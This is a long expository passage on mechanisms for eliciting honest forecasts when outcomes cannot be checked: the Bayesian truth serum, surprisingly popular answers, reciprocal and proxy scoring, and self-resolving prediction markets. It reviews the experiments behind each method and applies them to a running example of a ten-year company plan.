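The assumption about shared beliefs is harder to fix. Weaver and Prelec concede that people who give the same answer differ considerably in their predictions, and they doubt that anyone has a prior "uninformed by" her own preference. Lehmann points out that researchers could use the serum's own data to check whether people share a prior, but that no study has reported doing so. Data from other forecasting studies suggest that priors often differ widely, so the theorem can't establish whether the serum works on real people.

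### The surprisingly popular answer

In the table above, "favourable" is surprisingly common only if the plan will succeed. The company could use this to judge the plan, even if it paid all the reviewers the same. In a 2017 *Nature* paper, *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy turned the idea into a rule for combining answers. The rule is to ask both of the serum's questions and choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

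The rule can give the right answer when the majority is wrong. Suppose the adviser writes so persuasively that 90 per cent of reviewers like a plan that will succeed and 60 per cent like one that will fail. A majority vote will then approve every plan. But reviewers who know how persuasive the adviser is will allow for it in their predictions. If their prior probability that the plan will succeed is 0.5, those who like the plan predict 78 per cent approval and those who dislike it predict 66 per cent. When the plan will fail, the average prediction is about 73 per cent but the actual share is only 60, so "unfavourable" is the surprisingly popular answer. When the plan will succeed, the average prediction is about 77 per cent and the actual share is 90, so the surprisingly popular answer is "favourable".

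The reviewers have to know how persuasive the adviser is, but the company doesn't. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give an example in which the informed minority clearly knows how others will answer. Asked which US state is closest to Africa, most people will guess Florida. Experts know that the answer is Maine and that most people will say Florida. Their low predictions for "Maine" help make it surprisingly popular. Reviewers who see through a persuasive plan but assume that everyone else will too don't help in this way. Kong and Schoenebeck also cite work by Riley, who compared a similar rule with majority voting and found that each did better in some cases.

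Prelec, Seung and McCoy tested the rule on US state capitals, general-knowledge questions, dermatologists' diagnoses and the prices of artworks. It made about 21 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. Somebody already knew, or could know, the answers to these questions. Future football games are more like the ten-year plan, because nobody yet knows the results, and the rule has done less well on them. Lehmann describes a study by Lee and co-workers of predictions for National Football League games. Even when they used only the answers of people who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", the combined predictions were slightly worse than those of media experts. A replication had similar results.

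The rule determines which answer the company accepts but doesn't affect what the reviewers earn, so it gives them no reason to be honest or to read the plan. A company could pay reviewers by their truth serum scores and then act on the surprisingly popular answer.

### Invented names, coin flips and donations

To test whether the serum makes people more honest, researchers need questions whose answers seem private but can be partly checked. Weaver and Prelec showed people lists of names and terms, such as historical figures, brands and scientific concepts, and asked which ones they recognised. The researchers had invented a third of the items, so anyone who claimed to recognise one of those was lying, careless or mistaken.

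In their first experiment, 133 people went through 72 items. In the serum groups, the top-scoring third of participants won $25 each. In the other groups, a random third won the same amount. Some participants also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie. The second experiment involved 117 students and 60 items. The serum groups now earned or lost money on each answer according to its information score, and saw the payment immediately. The bonus for claiming to recognise an item rose to 25 cents.

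| Participants' incentives | Invented items "recognised", first experiment | Invented items "recognised", second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No serum | 20% | 24% |
| No serum, bonus for each item claimed | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum, bonus for each item claimed | 14% | 16% |

The serum had much less effect on real items. In the first experiment, the control group recognised 58 per cent of them and both serum groups 57 per cent. The serum groups also took longer (7 minutes 23 seconds against 6 minutes 28 seconds), so some of the improvement probably came from greater care.

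Weaver and Prelec set the payments so that honesty would earn more than lying. A participant in the first experiment who claimed to recognise everything would have gained about $4.17 in bonuses, while the chance of winning the prize was worth $8.33 on average. The result therefore shows that the serum can overcome a temptation about half the size of the reward it offers. If reviewers had a large stake in the plan, a company would have to raise its payments in proportion.

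The scores also matched the theory's predictions, at least in the serum groups. In the first experiment, claiming to recognise an invented item earned an average of −0.99 in the group without the bonus, and denying it earned +0.34. But when Weaver and Prelec calculated scores for the group with the bonus but no serum, claiming an invented item scored higher (+0.23) than denying it (+0.08). The formula rewards honesty only if most other people are honest, and in this group more people had lied than the group predicted, which made the lie surprisingly common.

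*Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) used much larger samples. The researchers asked online workers to flip a coin five times in private and paid them a cent for every head they reported. In the control group of 2,032 people, 43 per cent of the reported flips were tails. Another 1,822 people read that an algorithm developed by MIT researchers would assess their truthfulness, and that the top-scoring third would receive 50 cents. They reported 47 per cent tails, which closed more than half of the gap to the 50 per cent that honest reports would produce. Reports also became more honest in a similar experiment with dice, although all the groups still exaggerated their totals.

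Two teams have tested the serum on votes about charitable donations, where people tend to be more generous in theory than in practice. Weaver and Prelec asked participants to vote on whether everyone in the study should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. In a binding vote, 44 per cent were in favour, compared with 76 per cent in a hypothetical vote and 47 per cent in a hypothetical vote with the truth serum as an incentive. The serum seemed to remove the whole bias, but the four groups averaged fewer than 30 people.

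Barrage and Lee had obtained a weaker result with students in 2010. Lehmann reports that an average of 40 per cent supported a donation in binding votes, 81 per cent in hypothetical votes and 66 per cent in hypothetical votes with the serum. The serum did no better than a warning that people tend to exaggerate their generosity. It also worked only on women and on inexperienced participants, so it may not work well on a company's panel of experienced reviewers.

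Baillon and co-workers (2022) tested the serum on ordinary survey questions about health, well-being and knowledge of languages. According to Lehmann, the answers of people paid according to the serum did not differ from those of people paid a flat fee. The serum helped slightly when the researchers had preselected an answer. People tend to accept such defaults, but those paid according to the serum did so a little less often, which suggests that they were more attentive.

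### The promise or the formula

In nearly all these experiments, researchers told participants that honest answers would score higher but didn't explain how the scores worked. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and argues that the experiments are evidence for it rather than for the serum. If participants believed what they were told, any other scoring formula could have had the same effect.

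The coin flips support this objection. One person's flip of a fair coin gives no information about anyone else's. If everyone were honest, all participants would predict 50 per cent heads, about 50 per cent would report heads, and both answers would have an information score of zero. The theory therefore gives no reason for the scores to encourage honest reports, but the participants who heard about the algorithm still became more honest. Frank and colleagues found that people who reported more heads also predicted more heads from others, and took this as confirmation of the serum's main assumption. But this may be because people who cheat expect others to cheat.

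In their dice experiment, Frank and colleagues also tested the effect of the promise separately from that of the scores. One group of 1,010 people only read about the algorithm, while another 947 people also saw the current score of each possible answer. Both groups reported their rolls more honestly than the control group did. The results looked most honest in the group that saw the scores, but the distribution of individual rolls did not differ to a statistically significant degree between the two serum groups. So the promise accounted for most of the improvement. Lehmann also cites a 2011 study by Shaw and co-workers in which people judged the quality of content more accurately after such a promise than when a proper scoring rule determined their pay.

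The best evidence on the other side is a small experiment in which Weaver and Prelec didn't mention honesty or a truth score to participants. They gave 27 people the same 60 items as in their second experiment and told them only that they would earn money based on their own responses and those of earlier participants. After each answer, participants saw what they had earned.

Overall, they claimed to recognise 19 per cent of the invented items, compared with 13 per cent for the earlier serum group and 24 per cent for the earlier control group. But they improved as they went along, and in the last quarter of the survey they claimed fewer invented items than either earlier group, although only the difference from the control group was statistically significant. Participants in the second experiment who had both the serum and the bonus for claiming items had shown a similar trend, with their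 rate falling by about 18 percentage points over the survey. A promise made at the beginning can't easily explain a gradual improvement, so the payments must have had some effect.

The experiment is still not a full test of the serum. It had no control group of its own. The participants made no predictions, and Weaver and Prelec took the payments from the final scores of the earlier serum group. The payments were therefore fixed in advance by the answers of people who had already responded honestly. Participants may have learned that claiming unfamiliar names lowered their pay, without forming any view about honesty in general. Weaver and Prelec note that there was no particular reason to expect these participants to believe that others were being truthful, which the equilibrium requires.

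Without an explanation of the payments, participants in the experiment needed about 45 items with immediate feedback to overtake the group that had heard the promise. Reviewers of a single ten-year plan get no such practice, so the company would have to rely on the promise, an explanation or practice on a long series of earlier plans.

Weaver and Prelec think it is enough to assure people briefly that honesty maximises their expected reward, and that details could confuse them or encourage them to game the system. Lehmann objects that this assurance may be false, because it holds only if everyone else is honest and the theorem's other assumptions are met. In at least one study, by Zhou and co-workers in 2019, honest participants did not maximise their expected rewards. People who discover this may stop trusting researchers' instructions, and reviewers at a company that used the serum regularly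 would have many chances to discover it.

### Later trials

Lehmann concluded in May 2025 that the promise "robustly improves the accuracy of reports", whatever the merits of the scoring. Two registered reports, whose design and analysis reviewers approved before any data were collected, cast doubt on that conclusion.

*Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* (Schoenegger and Verheyen, 2022) repeated an earlier study by Schoenegger, which had found that the serum changed people's answers to four of seven questions on topics such as torture, free choice and moral responsibility. The new experiment divided 706 people into four groups. The first had the truth serum, with the usual promise and a £1 bonus for the top third. The second was offered the same bonus for "quality" but was told nothing about truth. The third made predictions alongside their answers for no bonus, and the fourth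 was a control group.

The serum group's answers did not differ significantly from the control group's on any of the seven questions. One question missed the significance threshold of 0.007 by less than a hundred-thousandth. The study was too small to rule out minor effects, but it could have detected an effect about the size Schoenegger originally found. There was also weak evidence that making predictions changes people's answers by itself, perhaps by making them think about other points of view. If so, researchers who ask only the serum group for predictions can mistake this effect for honesty. Neither study could show which answers were true, because the questions asked for opinions.

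Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, tried to make the promise more believable. Their 877 participants rated ten statements that many people would be embarrassed to agree with, such as "Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups". Two of the three groups had the truth serum, and the top half earned a bonus of 50 pence in each of two sessions. The researchers paid one of these groups the first bonus between the sessions, to prove that they would pay. Neville and Williams predicted that the serum would make people admit to more of these views, and that the early payment would strengthen the effect.

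The reverse happened. The average score for agreement was 25.0 in the control group, 23.1 with the serum and 22.9 with the serum and the early payment. The difference between the control group and the serum groups was about a third of a standard deviation, too large to plausibly be due to chance. The control group had also made predictions, so the prediction task can't explain the difference.

Neville and Williams suggest that participants who knew an algorithm was assessing them may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, or that the researchers may have misjudged which answers were embarrassing. For example, the participants were fairly young and may have found it quite acceptable to agree that younger people are usually more productive, and those who thought harder about it may have disagreed more. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. If the first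 is, the promise made people less honest, which would be a serious problem for any method that depends on it, but if the second is, the promise may have worked as intended. A change in people's answers therefore isn't enough to show that they became more truthful, and this also applies to the earlier studies that had no independent check.

Instead of promising participants that honesty pays, researchers can offer a payment that participants understand. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee tried this in their experiment with boxes and marbles, using peer betting, a simpler relative of the serum in which participants bet on how many others will give a particular answer. Participants put in more effort, and a promise can't have been the reason, because the researchers explained the payments completely and gave no hint that honesty was the best strategy. In a second study, which Lehmann also describes,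 10 per cent more people admitted breaking safety guidance on infectious disease when peer betting was used. This is consistent with more honest answers, since few people would falsely confess to this. But participants also said that they understood the task less well, and in a separate study a very similar betting method had no effect on honesty.

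## Reciprocal scoring, in which panels forecast each other's forecasts

Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021 for questions that may never be settled, such as how many lives a policy would have saved. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records and divides them into two panels that can't talk to each other. Each forecaster's prize shrinks with the squared distance between her forecast and the other panel's median. This method is easier to explain to participants than a truth serum.

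Lehmann calls this output agreement in groups. The idea goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared investors to entrants in a newspaper beauty contest, who win by picking the faces that other entrants pick. Karger and colleagues' main addition is to select the panellists carefully. They argue that if the other panel consists of excellent forecasters, the best way to guess its answer is to work out the right answer. They prefer to recruit superforecasters, people who finished in roughly the top 2 per cent in several earlier forecasting tournaments.

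The company could ask two such panels about the ten-year plan and pay them within days. It could also ask how its research would fare without the plan, and pay for those answers the same way.

### One diligent forecaster

People can match each other's forecasts without doing any work. In Karger and colleagues' example, an organiser asks Anna, Bob and Charlie how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search or 500 million after serious modelling. All three win a prize if their answers match, and otherwise nobody does. Any of the three numbers is an equilibrium if everyone writes it. The organiser can't tell them to write 500 million, because she doesn't know what serious modelling would find.

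Suppose that Anna always does the modelling, and that Bob and Charlie know that somebody will. Anna won't write 0, so they can win only by finding the number she will find. If the prize is large enough, they do the modelling too. Karger and colleagues point out that the lazy equilibria would also disappear with a million forecasters, even if nobody knew which of them was Anna.

But this argument works only if one dissenter can destroy the prize. The method that Karger and colleagues recommend for real tournaments instead pays people for being close to a median, which a single dissenter hardly affects. If Anna sits on a panel of 50 and the other 49 members write 0, the median is 0, and everyone on the other panel does best by writing 0. To rule out the lazy equilibrium, forecasters must expect about half of the other panel to be like Anna.

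Anna would have more influence if the organiser used the average. With one Anna on each panel and 49 people writing 0, the average is 10 million. The others would then do better to write 10 million, which would raise the average to about 20 million, and so on up to 500 million. But someone who had to do a lot of modelling to discover the first step would gain very little from it. Karger and colleagues chose the median to prevent a few outliers from distorting the results, which also removes Anna's influence.

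The argument also assumes that everyone who does the work reaches the same answer. This is reasonable for a long calculation but not for a forecast of pandemics over a century. If Bob's model gives 300 million and he thinks Anna's could give anything from 50 million to a billion, he can't work out what she will write by working harder on his own forecast. He may do better to choose a round number that others have probably heard of.

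To prevent laziness, Karger and colleagues suggest supplementing the prize by recruiting people who value their reputations among their teammates, requiring everyone to contribute visibly to team discussions, and asking outside judges to rate forecasters' written reasoning. These measures would probably encourage effort under any payment rule, including a flat fee.

### Shading towards the expected consensus

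Even if everyone on the other panel is diligent and honest, a forecaster can score better by misreporting. Under a squared-distance rule, her best report is the median she expects from the other panel, which may differ from her own belief.

Take a reviewer who liked the ten-year plan and gives it a 0.727 chance of success. Suppose that the other panel is large and that its members form their impressions separately. If the plan will succeed, 80 per cent of them will like it and the median will be 0.727. If it will fail, 70 per cent will dislike it and the median will be 0.222. The median she expects is therefore

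0.727 × 0.727 + 0.273 × 0.222 = 0.59.

By reporting 0.59 instead of 0.727, she reduces her expected squared distance from 0.070 to 0.051. A reviewer who disliked the plan should report 0.33 instead of 0.22. Each moves towards the middle because she knows most of the other panel may have had the opposite impression.

If this were all, the company would lose little, because it could still tell who liked the plan. But the members of the other panel can make the same calculation, which changes the median that everyone is trying to match:

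| | Reviewer who liked the plan | Reviewer who disliked it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest belief | 0.727 | 0.222 |
| Best report if the other panel is honest | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Best report if the other panel makes that adjustment | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| After many rounds of adjustment | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Each round roughly halves the gap between the two reports. If reviewers care only about the prize, the process stops only when everyone writes the same number, regardless of what they thought of the plan. Unlike under peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum, honest reporting isn't an equilibrium here.

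The problem is worse on the optimistic panel, whose prior is 0.9. Reviewers who liked the plan give it a 0.96 chance of success, and those who disliked it give it 0.72. But if the panel they are forecasting reports honestly, they can expect to score best by reporting 0.95 and 0.89, so the company would hear almost the same confidence from both groups.

Karger and colleagues' formal model avoids this result. In the model, a forecaster chooses how much effort e to put into research, at a cost C(e). The research gives her an estimate of the true number θ, and more effort makes the estimate more precise. She then chooses the forecast f that maximises

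−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e).

Here f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, α measures how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, and π is the size of the prize for matching. Her best forecast is a weighted average:

f = [α / (α + π)] × her best estimate of θ + [π / (α + π)] × her best estimate of f̄.

If the others report their research results honestly, a forecaster's own result is her best estimate of both the true number and what they will report, so she reports it honestly too. Larger prizes also encourage more effort. The two estimates are equal only because the model assumes a flat prior, meaning that forecasters consider every possible number equally likely before doing any research and so have only their own results to go on.

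Forecasters usually have some idea of the answer before they do any research. Suppose everyone starts by expecting 100 million pandemic deaths and gives this figure the same weight as the result of her own research. A forecaster whose research gives 500 million will then believe 300 million. She also expects other people's research to give 300 million on average, but because they will combine it with the 100 million they started from, she expects them to report only 200 million. The same applies to the ten-year plan, because reviewers start from a prior of 0.5 and no single impression completely outweighs it.

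Reviewers distort their reports less when they also care about the truth. If reviewers of the plan care equally about being close to the outcome and matching the other panel, their equilibrium reports are 0.64 and 0.30. If they care four times as much about the prize as about the truth, the reports are 0.54 and 0.37. So when forecasters have an ordinary prior, a larger prize may encourage more research but will also make them hide more of what they find.

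### Panels that share what they know

Karger and colleagues recognise that reciprocal scoring can discourage people from using private information. For example, a forecaster who has read a relevant article in an uncommon language has an incentive to ignore it if she thinks the other panel has missed it. They propose using large panels whose members share information freely. If each person on a panel of 50 has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. The forecaster can then assume that the other panel knows about it.

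The answer depends heavily on these numbers. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of finding the article, a panel of 50 misses it about 60 per cent of the time. With the original 10 per cent chance, a panel of 12, the size Karger and colleagues used in their own policy tournament, misses it 28 per cent of the time. Someone also has to persuade the rest of the panel that the article matters, or the median won't move.

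Sharing works much better for the reviewers' impressions of the ten-year plan. If all the members of a large panel honestly compare impressions before they forecast, they will be almost certain whether the plan will succeed, and their median will be close to 1 or 0. A reviewer who has only her own favourable impression then expects a median of 0.727 × 1 + 0.273 × 0 = 0.727, which is her own probability that the plan will succeed. She has no reason to shade her forecast if the people she is trying to match have seen everything she has and more.

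This calculation depends on conditional independence. If all the reviewers have read the same glowing summary, comparing impressions will make them more confident without making them better informed. Both panels will then give a bad plan a high probability of success, and their members will earn large prizes for agreeing.

### Scoring forecasts against a proxy for the truth

Proper proxy scoring rules, which Witkowski and co-workers proposed in 2017, are closely related to reciprocal scoring but don't need separate panels. As Lehmann describes the method, the organiser combines other people's reports, for example into a mean, and uses the result in an ordinary scoring rule in place of the outcome. Crowds usually forecast better than their individual members, so the combined forecast is a reasonable proxy for the truth.

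Lehmann suggests that such rules may work if all participants consider the proxy a better estimate than their own, but the ten-year plan example shows that this isn't enough. The median of a large honest panel has an average Brier penalty of 0.062, compared with 0.187 for a single reviewer, yet a reviewer whose honest probability is 0.727 still gains by reporting 0.59. Honesty is her best choice only if she expects the proxy to equal her own probability on average. An honest panel's median is too cautious to meet this condition, because each member has only one impression to go on. The company could correct for the caution by moving the median closer to 0 or 1, but it would need to know the prior and the quality of the reviewers' impressions to decide how far.

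Lehmann writes that Witkowski and co-workers acknowledge that their rules don't guarantee honesty in theory, and that they recommend the rules mainly for ordinary forecasting. Papakonstantinou and co-workers had proposed a similar scheme in 2011. In their scheme, an auction before the forecasts sets payments that cover the cost of each participant's effort.

The experiments have been more encouraging than the theory. Lehmann reports that Atanasov and co-workers (2025) tested proxy scoring on low-probability events. People scored against a proxy made significantly better forecasts than people who weren't paid for accuracy, and did about as well as people scored against the outcome with the Brier rule. This is useful for forecasting rare disasters, because a proxy is available even when the disaster hasn't happened.

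A 2018 study by Court and co-workers is harder to interpret. Participants predicted the box-office revenue of films in Australia and earned more if they were close to the median prediction. They did better than random guessing, but much worse than they did on other questions, which the researchers scored against the outcomes. Those other questions may have been easier. The study had only 167 participants and no control group.

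### A test on questions with answers

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in the same 2021 experiment that compared Brier scoring with no scoring. Participants gave five estimates for each of the ten quantities as of 30 June. They thought the outcome had a 5 per cent chance of falling below the lowest estimate and a 95 per cent chance of falling below the highest. The researchers told 428 of the 1,284 participants that the five people whose estimates came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters would win $100 each. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

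The table gives each group's median standardised error, where lower numbers are better:

| Group | Error of the middle estimate | Error of all five figures | Median time spent (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Reciprocal scoring and Brier scoring gave almost identical results when each group's median estimate was used, and both groups did significantly better than people who knew they would not be scored. When the mean was used instead, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring, improving on no scoring by 0.12 compared with 0.18. The two methods did not differ significantly on any single question.

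Reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse on all five figures together, though this may not mean that the participants knew less. Karger and colleagues measured error by adding up the squared distances between each figure and the outcome, and a forecaster can minimise that total by writing the same number five times. The measure therefore penalises people who honestly give a wide range. The typical range was wider under reciprocal scoring than under Brier scoring on eight of the ten questions, and the same on the other two.

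The groups also had different instructions. The researchers asked the unscored participants to answer as if they were talking with friends. They told the reciprocal group that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible, much like the promise that Lehmann thinks explains the truth serum's results. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment rule and how much from the instructions. The comparison with Brier scoring is fairer, because the researchers also told that group it would do best by stating its true beliefs.

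Participants under reciprocal scoring don't seem to have been very good at guessing the panel's answers. The superforecasters' median estimate for new COVID-19 cases in India was about 75,000, while the participants' median was about 122,000 under reciprocal scoring and 118,000 under Brier scoring. For the number of earthquakes in the world that day, the superforecasters' median was 180, and the participants' medians were 133 under reciprocal scoring and 130 under Brier scoring. Most participants probably just tried to answer the questions, as Karger and colleagues had hoped.

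In the experiment, ordinary participants tried to match a fixed panel of superforecasters, so Lehmann considers it closer to proxy scoring than to two panels scoring each other. The participants could reasonably assume that the superforecasters knew everything they did. Because the superforecasters weren't trying to match them in return, the repeated adjustments in the ten-year plan couldn't begin. Lehmann also notes that skilled forecasters might be better at colluding and more reluctant to use information that the other panel may lack.

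### Thirteen pandemic policies

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues scored two panels against each other. Each panel had about a dozen forecasters with excellent records, who spent two weeks forecasting how many people in the United States would die of COVID-19. They also forecast the number of deaths if the government immediately adopted each of eleven policies or two combinations of policies. The estimated effect of a policy was the difference between the forecast with that policy and the original forecast.

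The panels ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The forecasters expected the greatest benefit from a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would save more than 40,000 lives in 2020. They expected a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to save almost no lives that year.

Karger and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the method produces stable estimates. But the forecasters were trying to agree, because their bonuses depended on it, and both panels could read the same epidemiological models and news stories. Some of the ranking also followed from logic, since a ban on gatherings of more than ten people must prevent at least as many gatherings as a ban on those of more than fifty. Karger and colleagues concede in their 2022 report that agreement between teams "may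 reflect shared misconceptions".

The forecasts that assumed no new policies could be checked, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but about 379,000 people died. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. The typical forecaster had given less than a 5 per cent chance of that many deaths in the whole year. If the other panel's median for 2020 was close to 280,000, a forecaster who correctly predicted 379,000 would have earned a smaller bonus than one who predicted about 280,000.

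These errors don't show that the policy ranking was wrong, but later studies of similar policies only partly support it. Karger and colleagues cite research on 114 areas of Europe that found restrictions on large gatherings to be among the least effective measures, as the panels had predicted. The panels also considered a stay-at-home order the most effective single policy, but several studies found only weak evidence for it. The policies in those studies were often less strict than the one the forecasters were asked about.

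After the tournament, 19 forecasters completed an anonymous survey. Twelve of them wrote that they had always reported their exact beliefs. Seven had sometimes reported something else, with an average difference of about 15 per cent. The survey also asked about reasons for doing this:

| Reason | Forecasters (of 19) |
|---|---|
| Their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate | 7 |
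| They thought they could see patterns in how forecasters would respond | 5 |
| They thought the other team might be biased | 4 |
| They thought they had information the other team lacked | 3 |

The most common reason amounts to shading forecasts towards the expected consensus. Most of the forecasters didn't do this, which is encouraging, but the theory can't explain why if they cared only about their bonuses. They may have valued the truth for its own sake, or they may not have noticed that shading would increase their bonuses. A company that used the same panels year after year couldn't rely for long on forecasters failing to notice.

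### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest application so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). They estimated the risk of global catastrophes up to 2100 and tried to persuade each other. Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, says the tournament used reciprocal scoring for all forecasts beyond 2030.

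The institute asked people for their own forecasts and, separately, for predictions of what the experts and the superforecasters would say. It gave high reciprocal scores to those who predicted other people's forecasts most accurately. Asking for both removes the reason to shade a forecast toward the consensus, because a forecaster can state her own belief in one answer and her guess at the consensus in another. But if only the second answer is scored, she has no direct reason to take care over the first. Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* describes the exercise as mostly asking people with good records for their honest impressions.

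It was also a hard test of the assumption that careful forecasters reach the same answer. Participants had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views. The median estimate of the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. Even if Anna and Bob were both diligent, Bob would have needed to know which group Anna belonged to in order to match her forecast.

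A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* put the dropout rate at 19 per cent for superforecasters and 51 per cent for experts. One participant wrote there that the work had taken longer than expected, which reduced their motivation, while another mentioned the money as a reason to continue.

The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk from every source, including AI. The table compares the median estimates of all participants with those of the top fifth of each group by reciprocal score. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years.

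| Risk from AI by 2100 | All participants | Highest reciprocal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 2.13% | 1.82% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 3% | 0.24% |

If people who are good at predicting other forecasters' answers are also good at predicting the future, this is a reason to trust the lower estimates. Hadshar cites evidence that reciprocal scores are correlated with accuracy on short-range questions, but adds that nobody knows whether they are on long-range ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's short-run questions and views on long-term risk, so that accuracy doesn't help show who is right about the long run. The group of top-scoring AI experts also had only five members.

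According to Hadshar, superforecasters may have had higher reciprocal scores than experts simply because they knew what their friends thought. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other. They scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts.

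The false consensus effect could have produced the same pattern. Suppose two people each assume that superforecasters share their view of the risk of extinction from AI, which one puts at 0.4 per cent and the other at 3 per cent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent, so the first person will have an excellent reciprocal score and the second a poor one, even if the true risk is 3 per cent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that participants who were especially worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

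Before the tournament, Karger and colleagues warned that reciprocal scoring fails if forecasters can guess the other team's leanings and mirror them without doing any research. They wanted each team to see the other as unbiased and unpredictable. Their 2021 paper also described a version by Scoblic and co-workers that makes use of known leanings. Forecasters must predict what each of four schools of thought on China would say, so they have to understand all four before making their own forecasts. The tournament's separate questions about experts and superforecasters are closer to this version. The answers can show who understands the other side's position, but not which side is right.

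A company that ranked its reviewers by their reciprocal scores would face the same difficulty. Suppose most reviewers like the ten-year plan and one has found a serious flaw in it. If she knows the others have missed the flaw, she can predict their forecasts correctly and still give her own low estimate. If she assumes they have seen it too, her predictions of their forecasts will be too low and she will get one of the worst scores on the panel. The company will then give her estimate little weight, even though she was the only reviewer who was right.

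## Prediction markets that settle without an outcome

The reviewer who found a serious flaw in the ten-year plan would do better if the company scored her against someone who had heard about the flaw. A prediction market can be set up to do this. In an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. A self-resolving market pays traders according to its own later price rather than the outcome, so an early trader profits if later traders, who have seen her trades, come to agree with her.

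*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023, revised 2025) presents the first prediction market that settles without an outcome and has a proof that honest reporting is an equilibrium.

### Why a better-informed reference helps

Suppose the company scores a reviewer against the report of one other person, the reference, who hasn't seen hers. She liked the plan and gives it a 0.727 chance of success. If the reference has also read the plan and reports honestly, she expects the reference to report 0.727 with probability 0.664 and to report 0.222 otherwise, which averages 0.557. She therefore does best to report 0.557 instead of 0.727. Reviewers adjust their forecasts in the same way under reciprocal scoring.

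She has less reason to shade if the reference knows more. The table shows the forecast she expects from a reference who has several independent impressions of the plan, none of them hers:

| Impressions the reference has | Forecast expected by a reviewer who liked the plan | Forecast expected by a reviewer who disliked it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.557 | 0.430 |
| 4 | 0.639 | 0.330 |
| 10 | 0.698 | 0.257 |
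| 20 | 0.722 | 0.229 |
| Reviewer's own belief | 0.727 | 0.222 |

A reference forecaster with one impression stays close to the prior of 0.5 whether or not the plan will succeed. With 20 impressions, the forecaster almost always knows whether it will, so predicting their forecast is nearly the same as predicting the outcome.

The reference can be a single expert instead of a crowd. Suppose the expert spends months on the plan and forms the right impression 95 per cent of the time. A reviewer who liked the plan expects this expert to say 0.684, which makes the expert a better reference than four ordinary reviewers but a worse one than ten.

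### How the market works

Srinivasan and colleagues build up the reference's knowledge by letting reviewers see each other's forecasts:

1. The company announces an opening forecast, such as 0.5.
2. Reviewers take part one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, reads the plan and announces her own probability that it will succeed.
3. After each forecast, the company ends the market with a small probability α.
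4. The last forecast stands in for the truth. The company uses it to pay everyone except the last k reviewers, who get a flat fee.

A reviewer who moves the forecast from q₀ to q earns

r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − q) / (1 − q₀)],

where r is the last forecast. This is the negative cross-entropy between the last forecast and hers, minus the same quantity for the forecast before hers. If r were 1 or 0, it would be the amount by which she had improved the logarithmic score. For example, a reviewer who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.727 would gain 0.375 if the plan were known to succeed and lose 0.606 if it were known to fail. In the self-resolving market she gains 0.326 if the last forecast is 0.95 and loses 0.557 if it is 0.05.

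The formula is linear in r, so her expected payment depends only on the average r she expects, and she does best to report that average. If she is honest and later reviewers believe her, the last reviewer, who reports after her, will know everything she knows and more. A rational person can't expect someone better informed to differ from her in a particular direction, because she would already have changed her mind. The average she expects is therefore her own belief, 0.727.

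The company can run the same scheme as a market in contracts. If the last forecast is 0.9, a contract that would pay $1 for success in an ordinary market pays 90 cents.

### The temptation to exaggerate

An earlier reviewer can also try to mislead the last reviewer, who sees her report and determines her pay. Srinivasan and colleagues give an extreme example. The opening forecast is 0.5, and the first forecaster's evidence will lead her to believe either 0.49 or 0.99. The second forecaster's evidence is so weak that it barely matters. If the first forecaster believes 0.49 and reports it, the second stays close to 0.49 and the first scores about −0.693. If she instead reports 0.99, the second believes her, and she scores −0.055 because they agree on a confident forecast.

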